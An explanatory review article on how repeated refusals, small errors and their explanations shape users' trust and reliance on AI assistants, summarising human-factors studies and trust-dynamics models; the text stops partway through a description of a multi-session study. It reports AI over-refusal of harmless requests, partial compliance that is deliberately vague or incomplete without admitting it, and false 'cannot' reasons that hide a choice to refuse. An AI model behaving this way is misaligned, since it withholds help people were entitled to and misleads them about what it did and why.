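# How Repeated Refusals and Small Errors Shape Long-Run Trust in AI Assistants

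## What trust in an assistant is, and when it is calibrated

An AI assistant is a program, nearly always running on a large language model, that answers questions and does tasks people give it in ordinary language. People use the same one repeatedly. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 count of more than 700 million people a week using OpenAI's ChatGPT alone, mostly for information or practical guidance. Someone who asks an assistant ten things a day sees more than three thousand replies in a year. Most will be fine, some will contain a mistake, and occasionally the assistant will decline to help. Researchers who study trust want to know whether this history leads people to depend on the assistant about as much as its record warrants, or far more, or far less.

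### Trust, the beliefs under it and the behaviour that follows

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean a belief (the assistant is usually right), a readiness (I would let it book the flight) or an act (I let it book the flight). The most widely used definition comes from research on organisations and treats trust as a readiness. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor them. "Vulnerable" means that you have something to lose. Applied to an AI assistant, trust is a willingness to depend on it, based on expectations about its ability and intentions.

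Mayer and colleagues divided those expectations, the trusting beliefs, into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a manager may trust an engineer with a calculation but not with a call to an important customer. Benevolence is the other party's wish to do you good, apart from any profit in it. Integrity means keeping to principles that you find acceptable. Each can be present without the others. For example, a mentor who means well but does not know who matters in the company can wreck a career. Mayer and colleagues also warned against confusing trust with predictability. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but nobody will risk bringing him any.

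It is doubtful whether a chatbot can wish anyone well, so the scheme of ability, integrity and benevolence has to be adapted for machines. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) replaces ability with performance (what the automation does and how reliably), integrity with process (whether its algorithms suit the situation), and benevolence with purpose (why its designers built it). A user who suspects that an assistant's shopping tips favour its maker's business partners doubts its purpose, however well it performs. Researchers similarly divide failures into competence violations, which users attribute to lack of ability or knowledge, and integrity violations, which they attribute to dishonesty or bad principles.

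Lee and See also drew on Ajzen and Fishbein's psychological model, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. They treated trust as the attitude, whereas Mayer and colleagues treated it as the intention. In both accounts, trust precedes and differs from reliance, which is the behaviour of following the assistant's answer or handing it the task.

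Trust makes people more likely to rely on an assistant, but other factors also affect reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk among them. Inferring trust from reliance can therefore mislead. An office worker with forty unread emails and a deadline may forward a summary she does not much trust, while her colleague, who thinks the assistant writes excellent Spanish, may still write his own Spanish postcards because he enjoys it.

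### Satisfaction and perceived accuracy

In many chatbot experiments, people rate how satisfied they are or how accurate an answer seems, but neither rating measures trust or reliance. The two ratings can also lead to different conclusions.

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each had 18 exchanges with an AI system in a single session. Some replies were true, some were false, and in most groups a few were refusals. Participants rated their satisfaction with every reply and the accuracy of the true and false answers. They rated false answers as less accurate than true ones, but were still more satisfied with a false answer than with a refusal. At the end, they rated the systems that refused about the same overall as the one that never did.

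Even that overall rating doesn't measure trust alone. It averages 13 items, including "trustworthy" and "reliable" but also "likable" and "friendly". The items were so closely correlated that Nahar and colleagues treated them as one score, and a change in liking would look the same as a change in trust. The difference between liking and trust also matters in practice because developers train models on human preferences. If people who ask for the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850 prefer the wrong town to an admission of ignorance, training on their preferences rewards guessing.

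*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of refusing on measures such as satisfaction, helpfulness, frustration and willingness to use the model again. The results are good evidence about which refusals annoy people, but the study did not examine whether people afterwards depend on the assistant to the right degree.

### When trust matches reliability

Concern about matching trust to reliability predates chatbots. Lee and See wrote about autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers, and they took the terms "misuse" and "disuse" from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 work. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not. For example, when the automated navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would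 have helped, as operators in some paper mills did with their new automated controllers.

Lee and See attributed much misuse and disuse of automation to a mismatch between trust and what the automation can do. Trust is calibrated when it matches the automation's capability. Trust above that level is inflated (Lee and See called it "overtrust"), and they called trust below it distrust. A match on average is not enough, so they also defined three finer terms. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. If an assistant is right 99% of the time on spelling and 50% of the time on page references, but a user's confidence only drops from 85% to 80% between the two, resolution is poor. Functional specificity means trusting particular functions separately instead of the system as a whole. Temporal specificity means that trust keeps up with changes over time, such as an update that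 makes the assistant better at some things and worse at others.

Calibration therefore has two senses. The first is how closely the overall share of good answers a user expects matches the real share. The second is whether the user can tell which individual answers are good and which are bad.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They then compared those estimates with the probability the model had assigned to the answer, which users never see. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and they were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than the models' internal probabilities were. Longer explanations made people more confident, though the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations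 to reflect the model's own confidence narrowed both gaps. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, which have long been superseded, so the sizes of the gaps are out of date, but the method is still good.

Case-by-case judgement is hard for the models as well. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) collects results on how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The usual score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. On realistic factual questions, most results fall between 0.70 and 0.85. This is of limited use, because a model would have to discard more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

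### One hundred answers

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 correct and 20 wrong. User A follows all 100. User B follows 80, of which 76 are correct. User C follows 40, all of them correct. Over-reliance is the share of wrong answers that a user follows, and under-reliance is the share of correct answers that a user turns down. The last column adds the number of correct answers each user follows to the number of wrong answers they turn down.

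| User | Correct answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 20/20 = 100% | 0/80 = 0% | 80 |
| B | 76 | 4 | 4/20 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% | 92 |
| C | 40 | 0 | 0/20 = 0% | 40/80 = 50% | 60 |

If asked how many of the 100 answers they expect to be right, all three could say "about 80" and be exactly right. A may see no way to tell which answers are wrong and prefer a probable answer to none, while C may use only the answers he can check himself. Their average trust is the same and matches the actual rate, but their results differ widely.

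A user's trust can be poorly calibrated even if they follow the assistant as often as it is right. B and D both follow 80 answers out of 100 from an assistant that is right 80% of the time, but D chooses which ones at random. D can expect to follow 64 correct answers and 16 wrong ones, and to reject 16 correct and 4 wrong. That is 68 good decisions, fewer than A makes without discriminating at all. B does better only because B knows which answers to reject. The example is generous in assuming that only 5% of the answers B follows are wrong and that B rejects just 4 correct ones, which is much better sorting than is possible using the models' own confidence.

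B's 92 good decisions do not make B the best user for every purpose, because one kind of mistake can do more harm than the other. Let *w* be the harm from following a wrong answer and *p* the harm from passing up a correct one. The total harm is then 20*w* for A, 4*w* + 4*p* for B, and 40*p* for C. B does best when *w* is between a quarter of *p* and nine times *p*. C does best above that range, where drug doses easily fall, and A does best below it, where names for a cat could fall.

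*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) makes the same point using language models that must decide whether to trust a partner. A reliable partner's work may be worth checking when mistakes would be serious, and checking an unreliable partner's work is wasteful if the result cannot change the decision. In one scenario, six of seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced the expected loss by only 0.046.

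People mix up stakes and reliability when they talk about their own trust. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria. One respondent reported trusting the information fully when a mistake would not matter, but "if it has to be correct, then it's more like 70-80%". This person sensibly relies less on the assistant when a mistake would matter, though the importance of a question does not make the assistant less accurate. A survey that asks only for a trust rating would record this as a change of opinion about the assistant.

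Measures of over-reliance and under-reliance give users credit for agreeing with answers they already had. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that about half now use a stricter pair of measures, which require participants to answer each question themselves before they see the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas. Relative AI reliance is how often users switch to the AI's answer when they began wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often users keep their own answer when they began right and the AI was wrong. Suppose B already had 60 of the 80 correct answers in mind before asking, and was wrong about the other 20. If B accepted 16 of those 20 and rejected 4, B's relative AI reliance is 16/20, or 80%. B rejected one in five of the corrections B needed, but B's under-reliance is only 5% because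 it is calculated from all 80 correct answers.

### Small failures, and many of them

An assistant's everyday failures are mostly minor. A small error is a wrong detail in an otherwise usable reply, such as converting 350°F to 190°C instead of 177°C. In a refusal, the assistant declines a request because it cannot or will not meet it. An over-refusal is a refusal of a harmless request that the assistant could have answered. For example, a parent asks how much of an over-the-counter painkiller to give a child of a certain weight, and the assistant replies that it cannot give medical advice, although the dose is printed on the packet. In a redirection, the assistant declines but offers something related, such as a list of advice centres when a tenant asks for a letter disputing a deduction from a deposit.

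Partial compliance is harder to spot. For example, when someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, an assistant might recommend opening a window and reading the labels, without naming bleach and ammonia or saying that it left anything out. Zheng and colleagues, who introduced the category, describe such replies as appearing cooperative while being deliberately vague or incomplete.

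Any of these can be a trust violation, but doesn't have to be. A trust violation is an event that the user thinks fell short of what they had a right to expect. For example, an assistant that declines because it does not know the answer has done the right thing, and a user may well see it that way.

A serious failure, such as an assistant deleting a folder of family photographs, is hard to miss and forces the user to decide whether to keep using it. A small error, such as a wrong oven temperature, doesn't force that decision. It matters mainly as evidence of how often the assistant is wrong, and one answer is very weak evidence of that. An assistant that is right 80% of the time will answer five independent questions in a row correctly about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and one that is right 95% of the time will do so about three times in four. After five correct answers, a user can hardly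 tell which assistant they have. After a hundred answers, the weaker assistant will have made about 20 errors, give or take 4, and the stronger about 5, give or take 2. In principle, then, long use should produce calibrated trust.

It can do so only if users find out which answers were wrong. Jones and colleagues had people discuss five reasoning questions with an assistant, and measured reliance by whether people came round to the answer it argued for. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed an assistant with a perfect record 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. When they weren't told, they followed the perfect assistant 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48% of the time. Five conversations is a short history, but Raees and Papangelis found that most research in this area measures one-off interactions, and that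 few studies look at how reliance develops over time.

In a long series of interactions, a good outcome after a failure also depends on how much the user trusted the assistant before it. Someone who rightly expects one answer in five to be wrong has no reason to trust the assistant less after another wrong answer, but someone who expected perfection does. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 49% said that experiencing the assistant's fabrications had left their trust unchanged, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant one. Nobody can say which of these groups reacted well without knowing how much each respondent trusted the assistant beforehand. Likewise, a repair that restores trust to its level before an error is an improvement only if that level was warranted.

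Over-reliance and under-reliance count only the answers a user receives, so they leave out the effect of refusals on what users later ask. If an assistant refuses three tax questions and the user never asks about tax again, the user may miss a lot of good help. An experiment that scores only answers will not record this as under-reliance, because the user had no answer to reject.

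## How users classify a failure: mistake, choice or breach of principle

A user who stops asking an assistant about tax after three refusals has usually settled on a reason for them. She may think the assistant is weak on tax, which gives her no cause to doubt the recipes it gives her. Or she may think its maker is avoiding legal trouble, in which case she may wonder what else the company keeps out of the answers.

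Users can classify errors in the same way. Suppose an assistant gives a freelancer a tax estimate that is £400 too low. It may have misread a table, which is a competence violation. It may have had the right figure but given a more welcome one, which is an integrity violation. Or it may have used a rough approximation because its maker puts speed ahead of precision. Researchers who study robots call this a violation due to choice. It bears mainly on benevolence, because the assistant worked as intended and didn't deceive the freelancer, but something else came before his interests. The cause affects what he should expect next time, even though he is £400 short in every case.

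### Why one lie outweighs many mistakes

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) explains these differences with a model that the psychologists Reeder and Brewer published in 1979. People assume that a skilled person may perform well or badly, depending on effort and circumstances, while an unskilled person can only perform badly. They therefore treat one good performance as strong evidence of skill and one bad performance as weak evidence against it. For honesty, they give more weight to bad behavior, because they expect an honest person not to cheat in any situation and a dishonest person to cheat when it pays but behave well when someone is watching. They therefore treat one dishonest act as strong evidence of dishonesty and one honest act as weak evidence of honesty. In the paper's examples, a single home run makes someone a home-run hitter despite later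 strikeouts, and a single theft from an employer makes someone an embezzler even if years pass without another.

One lie can outweigh many truthful replies, just as one home run can outweigh many misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong hitter hits a home run in 20% of attempts and a weak one in 1%. A home run multiplies the odds that the hitter is strong by 20 (0.20/0.01), while a miss divides them by only 1.24 (0.99/0.80), so it takes about 14 misses in a row to cancel one home run. If a dishonest assistant lies in 20% of its replies and an honest one in 1%, the same arithmetic means it takes about 14 truthful replies to cancel one lie. For a user who believes that an honest assistant never lies, no number of truthful replies can cancel a lie.

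A series of honest mistakes should wear trust down slowly, and one impressive answer should restore much of it. A single deception should reduce trust sharply, and the loss should take a long time to repair. The user should also come to doubt the assistant's other claims, because someone who has caught it lying has less reason to believe it when it reports having checked its sources.

These predictions describe how people react to failures, and in the case of slips they ought to react differently. One brilliant answer shows what an assistant is capable of, but someone who uses it every day needs to know how often it is right. Take again the two assistants that are right 80% and 95% of the time. The weaker one is four times as likely to make an error (20% against 5%), while the stronger is only 1.19 times as likely to give a correct answer, so it takes about eight correct answers to offset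 the evidence from one error. A user who shrugs off slips and is overly impressed by one brilliant answer will trust the assistant too much. The usual excuse for a person's poor performance, that he was tired or wasn't trying, also fits a machine badly.

People don't cleanly separate failures of competence from failures of integrity. Kim and colleagues filmed an applicant for an accounting job whose former employer alleged that she had understated a client's capital gains, through ignorance of the tax code in one version and on purpose in the other. In a pilot study with 71 students, each version lowered ratings of both her competence and her integrity. Kim and colleagues suspected that this was partly because the video stopped right after the allegation, which left viewers wondering what else would come out. Users of an assistant often face similar uncertainty because they see the failure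 but never hear the cause.

People distinguish between failures of competence and failures of integrity in machines too. In a laboratory study of people working with a robot, *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf (2025) found that integrity violations did more damage to moral trust, while competence violations affected trust in the robot's performance. In *I Don't Believe You* (2019), a robot broke a promise to its human opponent in a competitive game, then itself framed the breach as a matter of either competence or integrity. The 82 participants were more likely to retaliate when the robot used the integrity framing and denied the fault.

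### A hazard blamed on an error or on a choice

The most direct comparison of errors with choices is *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), in which 44 students, nearly all Dutch, scouted an area for enemy troops in a simulated military mission in a video-game environment. A virtual partner led the way and warned of explosives. Half the students had a human soldier and half had a four-legged robot, though an experimenter in the next room controlled both. Partway through each mission, an explosive went off harmlessly a few metres ahead, and the partner explained what had happened. In one mission it admitted failing to advise the student correctly and said, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the other it said that it had picked the quickest route because they were losing time. Both explanations acknowledged the danger, and every student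 heard both, in varying order.

The students rated their partner's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5 at three points in each mission. These are the averages for the human and robotic partners together:

| Explanation | Belief | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
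| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

After the error explanation, students' belief in the partner's ability, integrity and benevolence recovered, though belief in its ability stayed well below where it began. After the choice explanation, belief in its ability rose, belief in its integrity did not change and belief in its benevolence fell further. This interaction of explanation, belief and time accounted for roughly 17% of the variation left after setting aside the other effects (η² = 0.173). Whether the partner was human or robotic made practically no difference (η² = 0.001). Students also liked the partner less after the choice explanation (η² = 0.347), but they were not significantly less willing to take it on another mission.

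The study had 44 participants, so the three-way pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies on the exact effect sizes. The explanations also differed in more than cause, since "I failed to advise you correctly" is close to an apology and the choice explanation contained nothing like it. Every mission included an explanation, so some of the recovery may be due to time passing. Students had to stay close to their partner throughout, so the experiment measured beliefs and not reliance. *Red or Blue Door* (2024) tried to measure reliance with a virtual maze in which 75 people could follow or ignore a drone's advice, but so few followed it that the planned analysis was impossible.

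The sensor explanation repaired more trust, but the choice explanation made trust more accurate. Students rated their partner's ability higher after it mentioned its weak sensor, even though the sensor was still weak. Some students' comments suggest this was because they saw the sensor as separate from the partner and blamed the sensor, even when the partner was a robot. Ratings of benevolence fell after the choice explanation, which was reasonable because the students had just learned that their partner would trade their safety for time.

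### What users can infer from a refusal

A refusal also invites the user to guess at a cause, and the wording pushes the guess one way or another.

| What the user gets | Natural reading | Belief most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| "I do not know" | The assistant lacks the knowledge | Ability, on this subject |
| "I am not able to" | It lacks a tool or function | Ability, for this function |
| "I will not" | It, or its maker, has decided against helping | Benevolence, and integrity if the user rejects the principle |
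| A mistaken safety refusal | It misunderstood, or it suspects the user | Ability or benevolence |
| An answer quietly cut short | None, until the user finds out; then concealment | Integrity |

By Reeder and Brewer's reasoning, "I do not know" should barely change users' opinion of an assistant, because one failure is weak evidence of incompetence and one honest act is weak evidence of integrity. "I am not able to" is similar when it is true, and users can often check whether it is. For example, an assistant without access to a calendar won't find Thursday's appointment however they phrase the question.

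A mistaken safety refusal is a failure of ability, because the system has wrongly classed a harmless request as risky, but to the user it can feel like an accusation. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people who used language models for mental health support, along with ten professionals, for *Beyond the Single Turn*. One man had remarked that a single drink now tired him more than it did when he was young, and the model replied that it could not give medical advice. He concluded that it was no longer on his side and began to worry about what would happen to the things he had told it. Another user felt "kind of betrayed" when a model declined to help him in an online quarrel, although he knew it was a machine with safety rules. These few users had relied on the model for emotional support, and someone who wants help with a spreadsheet may take a refusal less personally.

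Partial compliance does not reduce trust until the user notices it. One person Tang and colleagues interviewed had learned to spot stock phrases that steered the conversation elsewhere, and called them camouflaged. She found flat refusals painful but preferred them because she could tell when one was happening.

Current models seldom say they are unable to help when they refuse a harmful request. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason given. The models objected on ethical or legal grounds in 70% of refusals, gave no reason in 23%, cited their rules in 6% and cited a lack of capability in 1%. The reason affects who appears responsible: the assistant if it cites inability, whoever wrote the rule if it cites a rule, and the user if it objects on ethical grounds. The study did not test how users react, but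 a user with an innocent purpose who is given a moral reason knows it doesn't apply and may well take it as an insult.

### Does a policy refusal work like a choice?

"I will not" seems likely to work like the choice explanation in the military mission, because the assistant could help but gives something else priority. If so, users should still believe in its ability but doubt that it is on their side. Tang and colleagues' interviews fit that prediction. One user described flat refusals as corporate, which suggests that the user blamed the company behind the assistant.

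However, the partner in the mission exposed the student to danger before revealing its priorities, and Kox and colleagues thought this late disclosure might partly explain why integrity failed to recover. An assistant that openly refuses a request states its decision before anything has happened, and the user can go elsewhere.

*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of an actual refusal, and it had a different result. In its firefighting game, 38 people put out fires alongside a robot. Halfway through, the robot declined a call for help because it was guiding someone out of the building, which the player couldn't see. Half the players got only the message "I'm busy," while the others learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. Trust, which players rated from 1 to 10 during the game, fell from 8.11 to 4.26 without the reason and from 7.95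 to 4.74 with it, so the reason did little to reduce the initial drop. By the end, trust had recovered to 7.89 among players who had heard the reason, but only to 6.21 among the rest. Ratings of the robot's integrity, and of whether it acted as part of the team, rose over the game with the reason and fell without it.

With 19 people in each group, this is weak evidence, and "I'm busy" is curt as well as uninformative. Scores on a longer trust questionnaire, given before and after the game, fell by nearly the same amount in both groups, 6.35 points without the reason and 5.79 with it. Still, the robot kept its reputation for integrity even though it had deliberately chosen to go against the player's request. The effect on trust seems to depend on whether the user accepts the priority behind the choice. Most people will wait while a robot rescues someone, but fewer will accept danger to themselves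 so that a mission stays on schedule. If so, refusing to help stalk an ex-partner should reduce most users' trust only a little, and refusing to discuss the side effects of a common medicine should reduce it more. These experiments can't show how large either effect would be, because the robot was back after 30 seconds, whereas a policy of refusing stays in force.

### Refusal as a sign of principle

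Arguably, a refusal should sometimes raise trust, because it is hard to see what principles an assistant keeps to until they conflict with what someone wants. An assistant that won't forge a reference for a tenant presumably won't help his landlord forge a complaint against him either. On this view, a user who never meets a refusal has less evidence of what those principles are.

The integrity ratings in the firefighting game support this a little, but an experiment with a question-answering system does not. Nahar and colleagues tested whether people would rate a system's answers as more accurate if it sometimes said it could not answer, since they might take the refusals for caution. Participants did not rate the answers as more accurate, nor did they think the system was more confident in them. But the researchers had made half of the answers false in every group, whether or not the system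 refused, so participants were right not to give it credit for refusing. The experiment cannot show how people would respond to an assistant whose refusals made its remaining answers more accurate.

*Responsible (use of) AI* notes that it is unclear whether people attribute an AI's conduct to good intentions or simply to its programming. The article also cites research by Lyons and colleagues in which a robot's stated good intentions helped most when it had the most freedom to act on them. If users believe that an assistant couldn't have done otherwise, its refusal is no evidence of character, but it may still be evidence of how the system behaves, and that can be enough for users to depend on it.

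### False reasons, "can't" for "won't", and changed answers

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a competitor's leaked memo, and the assistant replies that it cannot open PDF files. An hour later it opens one, and its earlier reply now looks like a lie. One success could correct the belief that the assistant lacks a function, but many truthful replies may not correct the belief that it lies. The nearest evidence is about trust in people. Kim and colleagues found that when proof of guilt emerged later, trust recovered better if the accused had apologised than if she had denied the act. They had predicted this because the proof exposes the denial as a lie.

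However, an assistant can give a false reason for a refusal without lying, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect what caused the refusal. Users can't tell from the outside whether a false reason is a lie or this kind of error. The sensible response is to stop relying on the assistant's explanations of itself, without concluding that it lies about everything.

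"I can't" is harder to judge because it often means "I won't". A doctor who says "I can't discuss other patients" means that a rule forbids it. The robot in the firefighting game also said it couldn't come when it could have, but the reason it gave made its meaning clear. Without a reason, a user may mistake a rule for a missing ability and never ask for related help that the assistant would have given. Softer wording can make this worse. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees liked the way the companion app Replika said that it was still learning to talk about a topic. If the topic is in fact off limits, the phrase spares her feelings but is untrue, and she may ask again later because she expects the answer to change.

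An assistant may refuse a request on Monday and answer it on Tuesday, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested 876 harmful requests on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, under 20 settings that varied the randomness. The decision changed at least once for 32% of the requests. This figure is weak evidence of the rate in today's assistants, but any system whose refusals are partly random will sometimes treat identical requests differently. If it refuses a request one time in ten, two identical attempts will get different treatment 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9).

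When an assistant refuses a request on Monday and answers it on Tuesday, how the reversal looks depends on what it said when it refused. If it said "I am not able to", Tuesday's answer shows that the reason was false. If it said "I will not", the refusal now looks arbitrary rather than principled, which casts doubt on the assistant's integrity. If it said "I do not know", the reversal raises the most concern about accuracy, because Tuesday's confident answer may be a guess. In each case, the reversal may be due entirely to chance, and a user who knew that would treat a single refusal as poor evidence of what the assistant can or will do.

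### Refusal and reticence

An assistant refuses when it declines a task, and is reticent when it responds to an alleged fault without confirming or denying it. If a student asks for a list of sources and the assistant won't provide one, that is a refusal. If she asks whether it invented the source it gave her yesterday, and it replies that it does not comment on earlier answers, that is reticence, even though it sounds like a refusal. The reply withholds the fact she needs to decide whether yesterday's source was a mistake or a deception. If the assistant truthfully says it has no record of yesterday's conversation, that is neither refusal nor reticence.

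## How trust moves over a run of successes and failures

People who use an assistant every day seldom dwell on one failure, and their trust shifts again with the next answer. To follow these shifts, researchers have to ask about trust after every answer, but many experiments ask only once, at the end.

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured 75 people's trust in an algorithm after each answer in a memory test. Participants looked at 150 pictures, then tried to pick the one they had seen before in each of 40 pairs. For each pair, they chose a picture, saw the algorithm's suggestion, chose again and learned whether their final choice was right. They then rated their trust in the algorithm by marking a line scored from 0 to 100. The algorithm was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

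| First choice | Algorithm's suggestion | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Yang and colleagues describe three patterns, which they credit to earlier work. Trust at any moment depends heavily on trust a moment before. Failures change trust more than successes do, which researchers call negativity bias. The average person's trust stabilizes as they gain experience with the same system.

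The table also shows that the same error reduces trust more when it does harm. Trust fell by 5.0 points among people who had the right answer but switched to the algorithm's wrong one, and by 3.7 among those who kept their answer. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, because the algorithm was equally wrong both times. Similarly, a wrong date in a draft letter will probably reduce trust in an assistant less if the user spots it than if the client does, though it is the same evidence about the assistant. A correct suggestion also raised trust more among people who had been wrong (1.9 points) than among people who had already been right (1.2). This difference is easier to defend, since correcting a user's mistake shows that the algorithm can add to what the user knows.

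### Trust as two running totals

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned the three regularities into a formula. Their model keeps two totals for each user, *a* for good experiences and *b* for bad ones. A success adds *ws* to *a*, and a failure adds *wf* to *b*. Trust follows a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, and its average, *a*/(*a* + *b*), is the user's trust level. The starting totals represent what the user expected beforehand. A user who starts with *a* = 80 and *b* = 20 has the same trust level as one who starts with 8 and 2, but each answer changes the first user's trust much less.

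In this example with invented numbers, a user starts with *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, so trust is 0.80, and a failure counts twice as much as a success (*ws* = 1, *wf* = 2).

- After nine successes and one failure, *a* is 17 and *b* is 4, so trust is 17/21 = 0.81.
- After seven successes and three failures, *a* is 15 and *b* is 8, so trust is 15/23 = 0.65.

A single failure at the start would lower trust from 0.80 to 0.67 (8/12), and the user would then need to see eight successes in a row for trust to return to 0.80 (16/20).

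The model also gives the level at which trust settles. Suppose an assistant is right with probability *p*. After *n* answers, it will have added about *n*·*p*·*ws* to *a* and about *n*·(1 − *p*)·*wf* to *b*. As *n* grows, these sums swamp the starting totals, *n* cancels out, and trust approaches

*p*·*ws* / (*p*·*ws* + (1 − *p*)·*wf*).

For an assistant that is right 90% of the time, the invented weights give 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82. If successes and failures counted equally, the formula would give *p*, so trust would equal reliability. The next table compares both versions with the average ratings that Yang and colleagues' participants gave after their fortieth pair.

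| Reliability | Long-run trust, equal weights | Long-run trust, failures count double | Final rating in the picture test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.54 | 57 out of 100 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.67 | 74 out of 100 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 82 out of 100 |

The ratings are below the algorithm's reliability in every group, but this doesn't prove that people trusted it too little. People marked their trust on a line from no trust to complete trust, and a mark at 82 doesn't mean that someone expects 82 right answers in 100. Someone who knows that an aid is wrong one time in ten may reasonably mark their trust below 90. People did trust the better algorithms more, but the ratings can't be used to judge whether their level of trust was correct.

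Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who, over 100 trials, steered four simulated drones that warned them of threats. They predicted each person's trust from ten early ratings, one further rating every ten trials and the patterns of the other 38 people. The predictions had a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. For most participants, the model fit best when it gave a failure more weight than a success.

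### When a strong reaction to failure is reasonable

A user can react more strongly to failures than to successes without being biased. With the same starting totals, 8 and 2, and equal weight on successes and failures, a success raises trust from 0.80 to 0.82 (9/11), while a failure lowers it from 0.80 to 0.73 (8/11). The fall is four times as large as the rise because a user who already expects success learns little from another one. With equal weights, the fall is always *t*/(1 − *t*) times the rise, where *t* is the current level of trust, so it is three times as large at 0.75 and nine times as large at 0.90.

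In the picture test, a wrong suggestion lowered trust about three times as much as a comparable right one raised it (3.7 against 1.2, and 4.2 against 1.6). A user who gave right and wrong suggestions equal weight, and whose trust stood at 0.75, would have shown about the same ratio. Guo and Yang's estimated weights are better evidence of a real bias because they already allow for this effect, though they too depend on treating a mark on a line as a probability.

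Either way, these results are hard to reconcile with Reeder and Brewer's account of how people judge skill, in which one good performance counts for much more than one bad one. Users don't seem to discount a machine's bad performances in the same way.

### Users the model does not fit

Guo and Yang grouped their participants by how well the model predicted their trust and by how high that trust was on average, and found three types. Bayesian decision makers adjust their trust roughly as the model predicts, and their trust settles over time. Oscillators' trust swings widely throughout. Disbelievers report low trust whatever happens, and four of the 39 participants almost always reported low trust.

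*Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024) found the same three types among 130 people using a less accurate threat detector, which was right only 62% to 70% of the time. Disbelievers tended to score high on neuroticism and to expect little of the technology. Oscillators scored higher on extraversion, intellect, positive mood and masculinity. A decision tree using seven traits identified a person's type 70% of the time. But Chung and Yang measured 28 traits, and one or two of those would be expected to look important by chance. Other researchers should repeat the test before anyone relies on the list.

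Disbelievers had some reason to distrust the detector, though their trust may look badly calibrated. In the least reliable version, 36 of the detector's 44 alarms were false, but 54 of its 56 all-clears were correct. A sensible user would have checked every alarm and accepted nearly every all-clear. Chung and Yang found that disbelievers were the least likely to follow the detector blindly, which made sense for the alarms but mostly wasted time on the all-clears. A single trust rating cannot show whether a user trusts the alarms less than the all-clears.

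The types also affect how to read a graph of average trust. If trust swings up in half of a group and down in the other half, the average barely moves, and everyone's trust seems to have settled.

### The same adviser on different days

Each of these experiments took about an hour or less. People usually come back to an assistant after a gap, and in that time they may forget what went wrong or decide it wasn't important.

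In *Second chance for a first impression?*, Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) had 201 people use a mock housing website in three sessions, two days apart. In each session, participants did two searches for an imaginary tenant, such as a student in Delft who wanted a shared room for €300. Only one of the 12 homes shown met all the conditions. Participants could look through the homes themselves or ask an automated adviser to suggest one. Within a session, the adviser was either right both times or wrong both times, and eight groups covered every possible sequence of good and bad sessions. Participants filled in a 12-item trust questionnaire at the end of each session.

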